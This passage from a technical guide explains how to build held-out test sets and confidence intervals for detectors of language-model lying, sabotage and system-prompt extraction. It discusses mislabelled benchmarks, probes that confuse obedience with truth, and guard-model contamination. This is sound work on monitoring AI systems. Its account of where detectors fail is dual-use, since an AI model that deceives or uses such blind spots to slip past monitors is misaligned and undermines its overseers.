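The figures of 0.74 and 0.37 probably overstate the problem in Liars' Bench. The model that checked the answers can make mistakes. More importantly, it checked whether the marked answer was true, while the label is meant to record whether Llama said what it believed. If Llama believes a wrong answer but gives a different letter under pressure, the label "lie" may be right. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much the disputed labels affect results.

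Label errors also can't explain why some detectors fail in this setting. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class, they shrink the distance between AUROC and 0.5 by a fixed factor:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, the factor is 0.53, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71. Probes that Goyal and colleagues trained on instructed lies scored 0.49 on Llama's replies in this setting, even with the most training data. Correcting for the label errors would leave that score close to 0.5.

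Other labels can miss real lies. MASK checks whether a reply contradicts one chosen statement. In one scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model admitted that the staff knew, but invented reassuring details, such as the pests being nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the reply honest because it didn't deny the chosen statement. Smith and colleagues point out that such errors matter more for testing a detector on individual replies than for comparing how often models lie, which was MASK's original purpose.

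Careful labelling can reduce these problems. When Cooney and colleagues audited another version of the harm-pressure data, made by Wang and colleagues, the automated checker flagged only one label as wrong, and the researchers judged that label correct. The checker also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

### Detecting something correlated with lying

A lie detector might be useful even if it doesn't find lies. Cooney and colleagues describe a strong hope that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach. They think it is plausible that detectors will help auditors find problems, which is their weaker hope, even if the detectors respond to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour.

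There are good reasons to take the weak hope seriously. Sabotage does the same damage whether or not the model believes it is lying about it. A model might also have a harmful goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, and then even a perfect lie detector would find nothing when the model denied having it.

Suppose 5% of the transcripts in a large pool contain sabotage, and auditors can read 100 of them. If they choose at random, they will find about five cases. If they choose at random from those flagged by a detector that flags 60% of the sabotage and 20% of everything else, they will find about 14. This calculation doesn't depend on what the model believed.

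The weak hope still requires evidence, but that evidence is easier to get. Researchers have to show that a model organism behaves harmfully, which they can often verify from its actions, and that the detector helps catch this behaviour at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The most direct test compares auditors who have the detector with otherwise equally equipped auditors who don't. A detector could have a high AUROC and still fail this test if it flagged only cases that the auditors would have found anyway.

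Smith and colleagues suggest a related test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards successful lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful in that game. But the detector might only be detecting which role a player has, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with different games.

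Auditors also need to know that the correlation holds where they use the detector. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. They asked Llama-3.3-70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Eight of the nine versions of earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956 but usually ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the other four tests.

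The researchers' own probe scored 1.000. This is unsurprising, because they had designed its training data to separate obedience from truth by including questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. But the probe also scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, while the did-you-lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompt no longer indicated the label. An audit that relies on a correlated signal should therefore include harmful acts that follow the model's instructions as well as those that break them.

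## How to build a held-out corpus

A builder should decide which acts to include, and make most other decisions about the test set, before running any detector, because later choices can depend on the scores. The procedure below lists these decisions in order, using the lie detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 as an example.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and the population. "Finds lies in a customer-service assistant's English replies" tells a tester what to collect, whereas "detects deception" does not. Without such a statement, a team can end up testing the wrong behaviour. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet* blames a failure to generalise. But the harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors ask directly for harmful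 content, while ProtectAI v2 looks for injected instructions, so the zero may partly reflect the choice of test.

2. Define a positive in writing, including what to do with mistakes, fiction and half-truths. Otherwise the meaning of the label can drift during collection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives a usable rule for one part of that benchmark: a reply is a lie if the model denies knowing the user's gender but shows that knowledge in parallel tests. Using two rules in one corpus causes trouble. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labelled instructed replies by their instruction and spontaneous ones by a judge's reading of the text, so a difference between the two groups could come from the labelling. Labels that depend on a model's beliefs also need evidence of those beliefs.

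3. Collect positives and negatives from the same sources, in the same format and at similar lengths, so that a detector can't score well by recognising the source. For the lie detector, the builder can run one model many times on each scenario and keep both its lies and its honest replies. Matching has a price. If lies really are longer in use, a length-matched corpus removes a legitimate clue and makes the detector look slightly worse than it is.

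4. Hold out whole scenarios, templates, generating models and datasets. This keeps a detector from scoring well on wording or habits that it memorised in training.

5. Label without seeing any detector's scores. Suppose reviewers recheck only the lie detector's 90 false alarms among 1,000 replies, and decide that 20 of them were lies after all. F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.69. All 20 corrections may be right, but nobody looked for lies among the 810 unflagged honest replies, where each one found would have lowered F1.

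6. Remove near-copies of the detector's training data, found by the text search described earlier. Near-copies within the corpus can stay, provided that they count as one group.

7. Freeze the corpus and publish its hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. This prevents quiet edits after the results arrive. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a sealed exam for language models and recommend publishing the hash of an encrypted archive. If a scoring error turns up later, they would have the organisers disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission.

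8. Fix the threshold, the metric and the handling of failures in advance. A detector may time out or return an unreadable answer, and a builder who decides afterwards whether that counts as a miss can choose the more flattering option.

9. Score once and log every access. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, sets a total error budget before testing begins. Every audit that starts uses up part of it, even one that never finishes. If the budget allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a useless system and the team plans five audits, each can have 1%. Abandoning a run that is going badly then doesn't earn a free attempt.

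Two people should independently label at least a sample of the corpus. Their raw agreement can mislead when positives are rare. If each labels 10% of replies as lies, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, so 90% agreement gives κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate. Label errors can also change how models compare. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, on which one model made eight times as many errors as another, although the two had made the same number on the original.

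### How many lies, from how many scenarios

The number of positives limits how precisely a test can measure recall. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, written for medical tests, uses a standard formula that amounts to

positives needed = 1.96² · r(1 − r)/L²,

where r is the expected recall and L is the margin on either side in a 95% confidence interval. Dividing by prevalence gives the total number of examples to collect.

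With r = 0.8, the corpus for the lie detector needs 62 lies for a margin of 0.10 and 246 for a margin of 0.05. More exact methods give slightly larger numbers. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 264 positives for a margin of 0.05, which means testing 2,640 people if 10% have the deficiency. A team that can't estimate its detector's recall can use r = 0.5, which gives the largest numbers, 97 positives for a margin of 0.10 and 385 for 0.05. *Agentic Commerce Bench* also gives 97 as the minimum for a margin of 0.10. It warns that its own results, with about 30 examples of each kind of fraud, have a margin of 0.19.

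The false positive rate needs the same calculation. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, advises calculating the total sample size needed for each rate and using the larger. In one of his examples, 40% of patients have the disease, and the test should detect it in 90% of them and correctly rule it out in 90% of the others. Margins of 0.05 require 395 patients for the detection rate and 264 for the rule-out rate, so the study needs 395.

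All these numbers assume independent examples. If each scenario supplies m lies, and the detector's results on two lies from one scenario have a correlation of ρ, the required number of lies grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives figures for estimating ρ. One test has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.88 times as large when calculated with the questions grouped by problem as when all 2,500 were treated as independent. The square of 1.88 is about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05, so 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

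The next table applies ρ = 0.3 to the lie detector.

| Lies per scenario | Scenarios for a margin of 0.10 | Total lies | Scenarios for a margin of 0.05 | Total lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 | 109 | 545 |
| 10 | 23 | 230 | 91 | 910 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 78 | 3,900 |

Even with unlimited lies per scenario, the builder would need at least 19 scenarios for the wider margin and 74 for the narrower one. For the wider margin, going from 10 to 50 lies per scenario saves three scenarios but adds 770 lies to label, so writing more scenarios is usually a better use of time than sampling more replies. These numbers are minimums, because the formula is only approximate with so few groups.

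### Reweighting an enriched corpus

If 1% of real replies are lies, finding 246 lies means labelling about 24,600 replies. Most builders therefore enrich the corpus with lies and correct for it afterwards. Each example gets a weight equal to its class's share in use divided by its share in the corpus. For a corpus with 50% lies, the weights are

0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for lies, and 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 for honest replies.

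If a corpus of 500 lies and 500 honest answers is reweighted to 1% lies, the lie detector's 400 caught lies count as 8 and its 50 false alarms count as 99. Precision falls from 0.889 to 8/107 = 0.075, as in the earlier table.

Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty. A better detector, with the same recall but only 5 false alarms on the 500 honest replies, would have a measured false positive rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

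| False positive rate | Precision with 50% lies | Precision with 1% lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| 1.0% | 0.988 | 0.45 |
| 2.3% | 0.972 | 0.26 |

On the enriched corpus, precision appears close to 100%. In use, between about 25% and 70% of the flagged replies could be lies. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,100 independent honest replies. A corpus for a rare behaviour should therefore contain many more negatives than positives.

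The calculation corrects the proportion of lies but not the kinds of lies in the corpus, so it assumes that the detector catches the same share of lies in use as in the corpus. That is doubtful if the builder found the lies by running the detector itself, because the corpus would then contain none of the lies it misses and measured recall would be 1. To avoid this, the builder can also label a random sample of the unflagged replies. If 500 of 10,000 unflagged replies are in the sample and two of them are lies, each stands for 20, so the detector missed about 40 lies, though an estimate based on only two lies is very rough.

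### Holding out content and attack templates together

Examples often combine two parts, and a split that holds out only one of them can miss a serious weakness in the detector. *The Model's Tell* shows this with LeakGauge, which detects attempts to extract a model's system prompt. LeakGauge adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a score.

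The researchers combined 212 system prompts with 83 attack templates or with ordinary questions. They set aside 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the templates. This allows four tests: familiar prompts with familiar attacks (in new combinations), new prompts only, new attacks only, and both new. They also tested two variants. One replaces the added sentence with the first 20 tokens of the system prompt. The other adds nothing and uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. These are AUROC values averaged over eleven models:

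| Tokens scored | Both familiar | New prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Start of system prompt | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.902 | 0.894 |
| End of input | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.764 | 0.753 |

On familiar material, the end-of-input variant seems nearly as good as the added sentence and better than the start of the system prompt, but it is by far the worst of the three on new attacks. This is probably because the end of the input often contains the attack's own wording, which the variant can learn to recognise. Holding out the system prompts alone would not have exposed this weakness, because that barely changes the variant's AUROC.

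F1 for the added sentence falls from an average of 0.957 on familiar material to 0.931 when both ingredients are new. These scores use the thresholds that give the highest F1 on the test data, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably score slightly lower.

The strictest test has 1,600 attack examples, but they combine about 25 new templates with 64 new system prompts, so the sample size for measuring how well LeakGauge handles new attacks is closer to 25 than to 1,600. The harmless questions in all four tests come from a single collection, Natural Questions, so none of the tests would show whether a detector was recognising that collection's style.

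A stricter splitting rule does not always lower the score. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, LeakGauge reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained on attacks from one published collection and tested on another, compared with 0.975 for the same model on the strictest of the four tests. The second collection may contain easier attacks.

Holding out several ingredients together uses up data quickly. With two ingredients and 30% of each set aside, only 9% of the combinations are new in both. Adding generating models as a third ingredient would leave 2.7%, and adding datasets as a fourth would leave 0.8%. A builder who plans for this can generate extra examples for the strictest test instead of relying on the few that a random draw provides.

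### Checks to run before release

A corpus built by following the whole procedure can still have an unnoticed flaw. *Agentic Commerce Bench* runs automatic checks for such flaws, and two of these checks block the release if they fail. The benchmark simulates twenty kinds of fraud against agents that make payments. Gordon AI employees wrote both the benchmark and the main detectors it tests, so they could easily have built data that suits their own detectors.

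#### Nuisance features

The first blocking check trains a classifier on features that no detector is allowed to use, such as session length and summaries of the amounts paid. The release fails if this classifier can separate any kind of fraud from honest traffic. For the lie detector, the features could be reply length, number of turns and use of lists. If these predict the label on new scenarios, the lies differ from the honest replies in something other than lying, and the builder has to match the two sets of replies more closely.

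*Agentic Commerce Bench* also requires the intended features to overlap between classes. Its overcharging sellers ask for 1.15 to 1.70 times the quoted price, and 14.6% of honest purchases also exceed 1.15 times the quote. If the classes didn't overlap, a threshold placed in the gap would separate them perfectly and the test would be uninformative. The benchmark's detectors caught 3% of the overcharging in the overlapping data.

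Goehausen and Sousa check length differently. They measure its correlation with their detector's score and treat a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 as a warning. This tests the detector instead of the corpus. It can't replace the first check, because even a detector that responds only to content would show a correlation if the attacks in the corpus were longer.

#### Where the numbers came from

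The second blocking check stops the release if any constant that could affect the results has no recorded source. Any number that appears in both the traffic generator and the detectors also needs an explanation in a separate ledger. Otherwise an author could, even by accident, generate fraud just above a detector's limit. The equivalent for a corpus of real replies is a record of each reply's origin and of every edit to it.

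#### Dataset identity

The builder can train another classifier to predict which source each example came from. High accuracy is harmless if every source has the same proportion of lies. They should therefore replace each predicted source with its proportion of lies, use that as a score, and compute AUROC against the labels. A result close to 0.5 means recognising the source does not help to detect lies.

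Goehausen and Sousa run a related check, in which they use a classifier to distinguish training examples from test examples and want an AUROC of about 0.5. Any random split of one pool should pass, even if an example's source predicts its label, but a corpus from new sources should fail because its text differs from the training data. For a held-out corpus, a score near 0.5 would be a reason to check whether the sources really are new.

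#### Shuffled labels

The builder also retrains the detector many times on labels shuffled by group, to expose leakage through copies. The scores should centre on chance.

#### Detectors of known strength

Scores on a corpus should put detectors in the right order when that order is already known. *Agentic Commerce Bench* tested this by weakening its own detection pipeline to keep 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its signal, and the benchmark ranked the five versions correctly. A builder can run the same test on the lie detector by replacing some of its verdicts with random ones that flag 17% of replies, which is the detector's usual rate at 10% prevalence. Keeping 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the original verdicts gives an expected F1 of 0.13, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48 or 0.59. If the corpus doesn't reproduce that order, it is too small or its labels are too noisy to compare real detectors.

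A badly confounded corpus could still pass this check, because a detector that relies entirely on a shortcut such as reply length would also get steadily worse as random verdicts replaced its own. The corpus therefore needs the nuisance-feature check as well.

Low scores also need a control, to show that the detector was working. In one study, garak, a widely used security scanner, caught none of four kinds of fraud that show in an agent's reasoning. It did flag an obvious jailbreak, so the scanner was working and the zeros mean that it doesn't detect this kind of fraud. The same study included a fraud that none of the simulated evidence could reveal, in which the seller charges full price but delivers a cheaper service. As expected, the detectors flagged these cases no more often than honest sessions (4% against 6.5%). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language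 Models* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds is a false alarm.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* passed the checks, but its text is not varied enough. Its 758 passages of agent reasoning contain only 51 distinct strings, which the paper discloses. Counting distinct texts and groups is quick and would also belong on the list of checks.

### Secrecy and outside checking

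Publishing a corpus lets anyone inspect the labels, but the text may then enter the training data of later models. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private because nobody can undo such contamination. The risk is greatest for detectors that use a language model as a judge, since the judge may have seen the test replies and their labels.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Accuracy for Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a cause, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The new attacks mostly pose as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the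 145 new ones, so a guard model that rarely flags anything would also score lower on the new set. The public score was a poor guide to accuracy on the new prompts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from contamination.

Cruz and Aji cite a cleaner comparison, in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems that closely imitated GSM8k. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on them. Because the new problems were meant to match the old ones in kind, exposure to the old problems is a more plausible explanation for this drop.

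A serious drawback of keeping a corpus private is that outsiders have to trust the owner's labels. Cooney and colleagues could question the answer key behind Liars' Bench only because the questions were available. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes showing reviewers small random portions of a live test as images that they can't copy, then publishing everything once the test is retired.

The owner could still choose which portion to show. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol that prevents this:

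1. The owner computes a hash of every item, mixed with secret random data so that nobody can confirm a guess about its content.
2. The owner registers the list of hashes with several independent servers.
3. A public network that neither side controls produces a random number a few seconds later.
4. That number determines which items the owner must reveal, and anyone can check them against the registered hashes.

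If reviewers check each item with probability p and k items are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Checking 10% of a corpus therefore has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of 50 mislabelled replies, but only a 10% chance of finding a single mislabelled reply. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see.

An owner might register the same data several times and show only the best draw. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and each draw opens 10% of the items, a single draw misses all ten 35% of the time. With five secret attempts, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. The protocol therefore allows only one registration, under a name agreed in advance. Even then, the protocol can't show that the owner registered the right population, because an owner could leave out every hard lie before computing the hashes and each revealed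 item would still pass.

For most teams, a reasonable compromise is to keep the corpus private while it is in use, let outside reviewers inspect a random sample, and publish the whole corpus when a replacement is ready. The team should remove the inspected items from the test set, so each inspection makes it smaller.

### Ageing and elicited positives

Even a private corpus goes out of date, because its lies come from particular models and a later model may lie about different things or in a different style. A text-based detector can keep its score on the old replies while doing worse on new ones. Replacing the whole corpus for each new model would avoid this, but then nobody could tell whether a lower score came from the detector or from harder examples.

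One way to separate the two is to keep part of the corpus fixed and add a new batch for each generation of models. If a detector's score is stable on the fixed part but falls on the new batch, the replies have changed. A new model also has new activations, so the builder of a probe has to run the new model on the old replies, retrain the probe, and bear in mind that the new model did not write them.

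When a behaviour such as lying is rare, a builder who needs 246 examples may have to instruct a model to produce most of them. A score pooled over instructed and spontaneous examples can then hide poor performance on the spontaneous ones. The detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did badly on spontaneous lies, but their AUROC over all lies was 0.94 for one model and 0.98 for the other, because most of the lies were instructed.

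The builder should therefore report recall separately for spontaneous and instructed lies, even if there are too few spontaneous ones for a narrow interval. With 20 spontaneous lies and a recall of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.22. That is small enough to distinguish a detector that catches half of the spontaneous lies from one that catches nearly all of them, which isn't possible from the pooled score alone.

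### What a report must state

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, offer a checklist of 32 items for scientific work based on machine learning, from the population of interest to the contexts in which the findings may not hold. They also give a good reason to publish details with the score instead of promising them on request. In one survey that they cite, 1,792 papers had promised to share data on request, and 1,669 did not share it. Adapted to behavioural detectors, their checklist suggests that a report should state:

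- the claim, the population it covers, and how the builder sampled the corpus from that population;
- the written definition of a positive, who or what applied it, how often labellers agreed, and whether they could see detector scores;
- the number of positives and negatives from each source, the number of independent groups in each class, and any exclusions, with reasons;
- which scenarios, templates, generating models and datasets the builder held out of training, how the search for near-copies worked, and any known overlap with pretraining data;
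- the exact version of the detector, including its prompt and preprocessing (Goehausen and Sousa note that the deployed Gate has extra training on internal data and may score differently from the version they tested);
- the threshold, the data used to choose it, and how many variants the team tried;
- true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for each source, from which readers can recompute F1 and reweight it to another prevalence;
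- the prevalence in the corpus and the expected prevalence in use;
- the scores of a detector that flags everything and of a classifier that uses only nuisance features;
- a confidence interval for each main score, with the unit that the builder resampled;
- the hash and date of the frozen corpus, and a log of every run on it, including abandoned ones;
- the result of every check before release, including those that failed and what the builder changed in response.

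## Bootstrap confidence intervals for F1

The lie detector's F1 of 0.593 comes from one sample of 1,000 replies, and another such sample would give a slightly different F1. A confidence interval shows how large these differences are likely to be. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true F1, which is the F1 on an unlimited supply of such replies. The share of intervals that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

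### Why F1 has no simple exact interval

A confidence interval is easier to compute for recall than for F1. If a test set has 100 lies and the detector catches each one independently with the same probability, the number caught follows a binomial distribution, so recall has an exact binomial interval. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and no standard distribution describes this ratio directly, because all three counts vary from sample to sample and TP is in both the numerator and the denominator.

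Lam, Gopal and Jiang (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, compare methods that get around the problem when examples are independent. These use a related quantity,

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), from which F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*).

The denominator of F* is the number of replies that are lies, flagged, or both. Given that number, the true positive count is binomial. The lie detector has 80 true positives among 190 such replies, so the exact interval for F* is 0.350 to 0.495. Converting both ends to F1 gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.66.

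This shortcut requires independent replies and a number of lies that was not fixed in advance, so it does not suit a corpus with several replies per scenario or one built to contain exactly 100 lies. The bootstrap can handle both kinds of corpus. It can also compare two detectors, which Lam and colleagues leave to future work.

### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it.

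1. Run the detector on the test set once, and record the label and verdict for each of the 1,000 replies.
2. Draw 1,000 replies from these at random, with replacement. Some replies will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Count TP, FP and FN in this resample and compute F1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 values of F1.
5. Sort the values. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

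One resample might contain 76 true positives, 23 false negatives, 95 false positives and 806 true negatives, for an F1 of 152/270 = 0.563. Over all the resamples, the interval for the lie detector is about 0.52 to 0.66, which matches the interval from the exact method. Its lower end is far above the 0.18 that a detector would get by flagging everything.

More resamples make the ends of the interval more stable from run to run, but they don't correct a bias or make the interval narrower, which requires more test data.

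### Resampling groups instead of rows

Step 2 treats the replies as independent. If the 1,000 replies come from 100 scenarios, ten from each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier sample-size formula gives a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.5 = 5.5. The test set then provides only as much information as about 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 180 independent replies. If the same correlation applies to each reply's effect on F1, the margin of error rises from 0.07 to about 0.16.

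To allow for this, the builder draws 100 scenarios with replacement in step 2 and includes every reply from each scenario drawn. *RDMA* (2025), which describes a system for finding rare diseases in health records, likewise resamples whole documents. For each of 1,000 resamples, it adds up the counts over the documents drawn and computes F1 from the totals.

The choice of unit can affect the interval more than anything else in the calculation. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 700 segments of data from ten participants and a pooled accuracy of 0.857. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 0.829 to 0.881, while resampling participants gives 0.677 to 0.916.

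Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifier evaluations with about 30 texts per person. The classifier was right on 90% of texts overall, and results for texts by the same person had a correlation of about 0.1. A 95% confidence interval that ignored the grouping by person contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

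Resampling groups does not fully solve the problem when there are few groups. With 20 people in the same simulation, coverage was 91.7%. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person drawn, raised it to 94.7%. When each person wrote only about three texts, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary, so Anglin recommends it only for groups with more texts.

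No version of the bootstrap works well with only a handful of groups. The Rwandan evaluation set with 17,942 rows had only five groups, which allow just 126 different resamples, however many times the program draws.

### Fixed or varying class counts

In the basic bootstrap, the number of lies varies between resamples, usually from about 80 to 120. A stratified bootstrap instead draws 100 lies and 900 honest replies each time. For the lie detector, this narrows the interval from 0.52–0.66 to about 0.54–0.65.

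The right version of the bootstrap depends on how the builder collected the data. If the 1,000 replies are a random sample of traffic, the share of lies in that traffic is uncertain, and an interval for F1 in use should include that uncertainty. If the builder set out to collect 100 lies and 900 honest replies, a repeat of the study would have the same counts, so the bootstrap should keep them fixed. The interval then describes F1 at a prevalence of exactly 10%.

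A builder can estimate F1 at another prevalence by computing recall and the false positive rate in each resample and putting them into the F1 formula with the new prevalence. If 1% of examples are lies, the lie detector's F1 is 0.137, with an interval of about 0.11 to 0.17.

*Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, resampled the 21 patients in its test set separately from the 60 healthy people. The intervals for F1 were between 0.10 and 0.49 wide, with a median width of 0.23, so many of the differences between methods would be hard to tell from chance. The intervals would probably have been wider if the number of patients had varied between resamples.

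### Comparing two detectors on the same rows

Two detectors can have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better on the test data. For example, a second lie detector might catch the same 80 lies but raise only 60 false alarms, all on replies that the first detector also flags. Its F1 would be 0.667, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.73, which overlaps the first detector's interval of 0.52 to 0.66.

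The overlap between the two confidence intervals is misleading because the detectors share most of their uncertainty. A resample with many missed lies or difficult honest replies lowers both F1 scores. In a paired bootstrap, the builder scores both detectors on each resample and records the difference in F1.

| Method | Difference in F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate resamples for each detector | 0.074 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
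| Same resamples for both | 0.074 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Miller gives the general reason. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so pairing helps whenever two detectors tend to find the same examples hard. If the examples come in groups, the builder draws whole groups and scores both detectors on them.

Pairing requires each detector's verdict on each example, but many reports publish only totals. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only totals when reanalysing the published scores of nine language models on the 14,042-question MMLU test, so the comparison was unpaired. After correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant. A paired analysis might have found some of these gaps significant.

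The software Chandrahas describes can resample groups and produce paired intervals, but those intervals are for the average difference in scores on individual items. They suit recall and the false positive rate. F1 isn't an average over items, so the builder has to recompute it from the counts in each resample.

### Choosing the threshold again in each resample

If the builder chose the threshold on validation data, it should stay the same in every resample, and the interval then describes that finished detector. If the builder chose it on the test data, keeping it fixed leaves out a source of variation, because another test set would have led to a different threshold.

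*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives a rule for calibration, the step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Calibration fitted on separate data is part of the system and stays fixed across resamples, while calibration fitted on the test data needs refitting in each one. Similarly, a builder who chose the threshold on the test data should choose it again in each resample, using the same method.

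Picking the best probe again in each resample captures the variability of the choice but does not remove the selection bias. In the earlier example of 20 equally good probes with a true F1 of 0.70, the best measured F1 averages 0.775. Repeating the choice in each resample raises the average winning score to about 0.81 and moves the interval further from the true F1, because resampling adds a second round of chance differences to the first.

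A better use of the bootstrap is to choose the threshold on each resample and score it on the roughly 37% of replies left out. These scores have no selection bias, but choosing the threshold on separate validation data is simpler.

### When there are too few positives

Bootstrap resamples contain only the errors and successes already in the test set. If a detector catches all 30 lies in a test set, it catches every lie in every resample, so the interval for recall runs from 1 to 1. But a detector that misses 5% of lies has a 21% chance of catching all 30.

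In Anglin's simulations, bootstrap intervals for a true recall of 0.95 contained that value only 66% of the time with 20 positives and 38% of the time with ten. The chance of catching all 20 positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When that happens, both ends of the interval are 1, so it excludes the true value. This accounts for nearly all of the failures with 20 positives.

F1 has the same weakness. With 10% positives, coverage for F1 rarely reached 90% on test sets of 30 to 100 texts, and was often still below 95% on sets of 100 to 300. The BCa version of the bootstrap shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skew. It improved coverage for proportions, but not enough when a proportion was near 1 and there were fewer than about 50 to 75 examples.

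Resamples may also contain no positives at all. If a test set of 1,000 replies has three lies, the chance that a resample contains none is

(1 − 3/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Recall is undefined in resamples with no lies, and F1 is either 0 or undefined. Setting F1 to 0 in these resamples pulls the lower end of a 95% interval down to 0, because they make up more than 2.5% of all resamples. Anglin drops them, whereas *RDMA* sets undefined values to 0. Stratifying by class gives every resample three lies, but the interval then does not reflect the possibility that another sample would have had one lie or six.

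### Exact and Wilson intervals

Recall, precision and the false positive rate are simple proportions, so for independent examples there is no need to bootstrap them. Let k be the number of successes in n examples. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval consists of all the true rates that the data don't rule out:

- The lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%.
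- The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%.

When a detector catches all 30 lies, the lower limit solves p³⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.88.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually a little narrower. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

It moves the centre towards one half, roughly as if the test had contained two extra successes and two extra failures. The textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), lacks this correction and gives an interval of zero width when p̂ is 0 or 1.

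| Measure | Observed | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 80 of 100 | 0.800 | 0.711–0.867 | 0.708–0.873 |
| Precision, 80 of 170 | 0.471 | 0.397–0.545 | 0.394–0.549 |
| False positive rate, 90 of 900 | 0.100 | 0.082–0.121 | 0.081–0.122 |
| Recall, 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 0.886–1.000 | 0.884–1.000 |

Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are somewhat wider. Both methods assume independent examples. For grouped data, Anglin replaces n with the effective sample size and also corrects for the number of groups, which brought coverage close to 95% in the simulations.

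### Small evaluations of language models

Two papers on language model evaluations disagree about how much care small test sets need. Miller recommends a standard error based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. On this view, the bootstrap is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. F1 over a whole test set is complicated in this sense. (Some question-answering tests instead give each answer its own F1 for word overlap and average these, and the theorem does apply to that average.)

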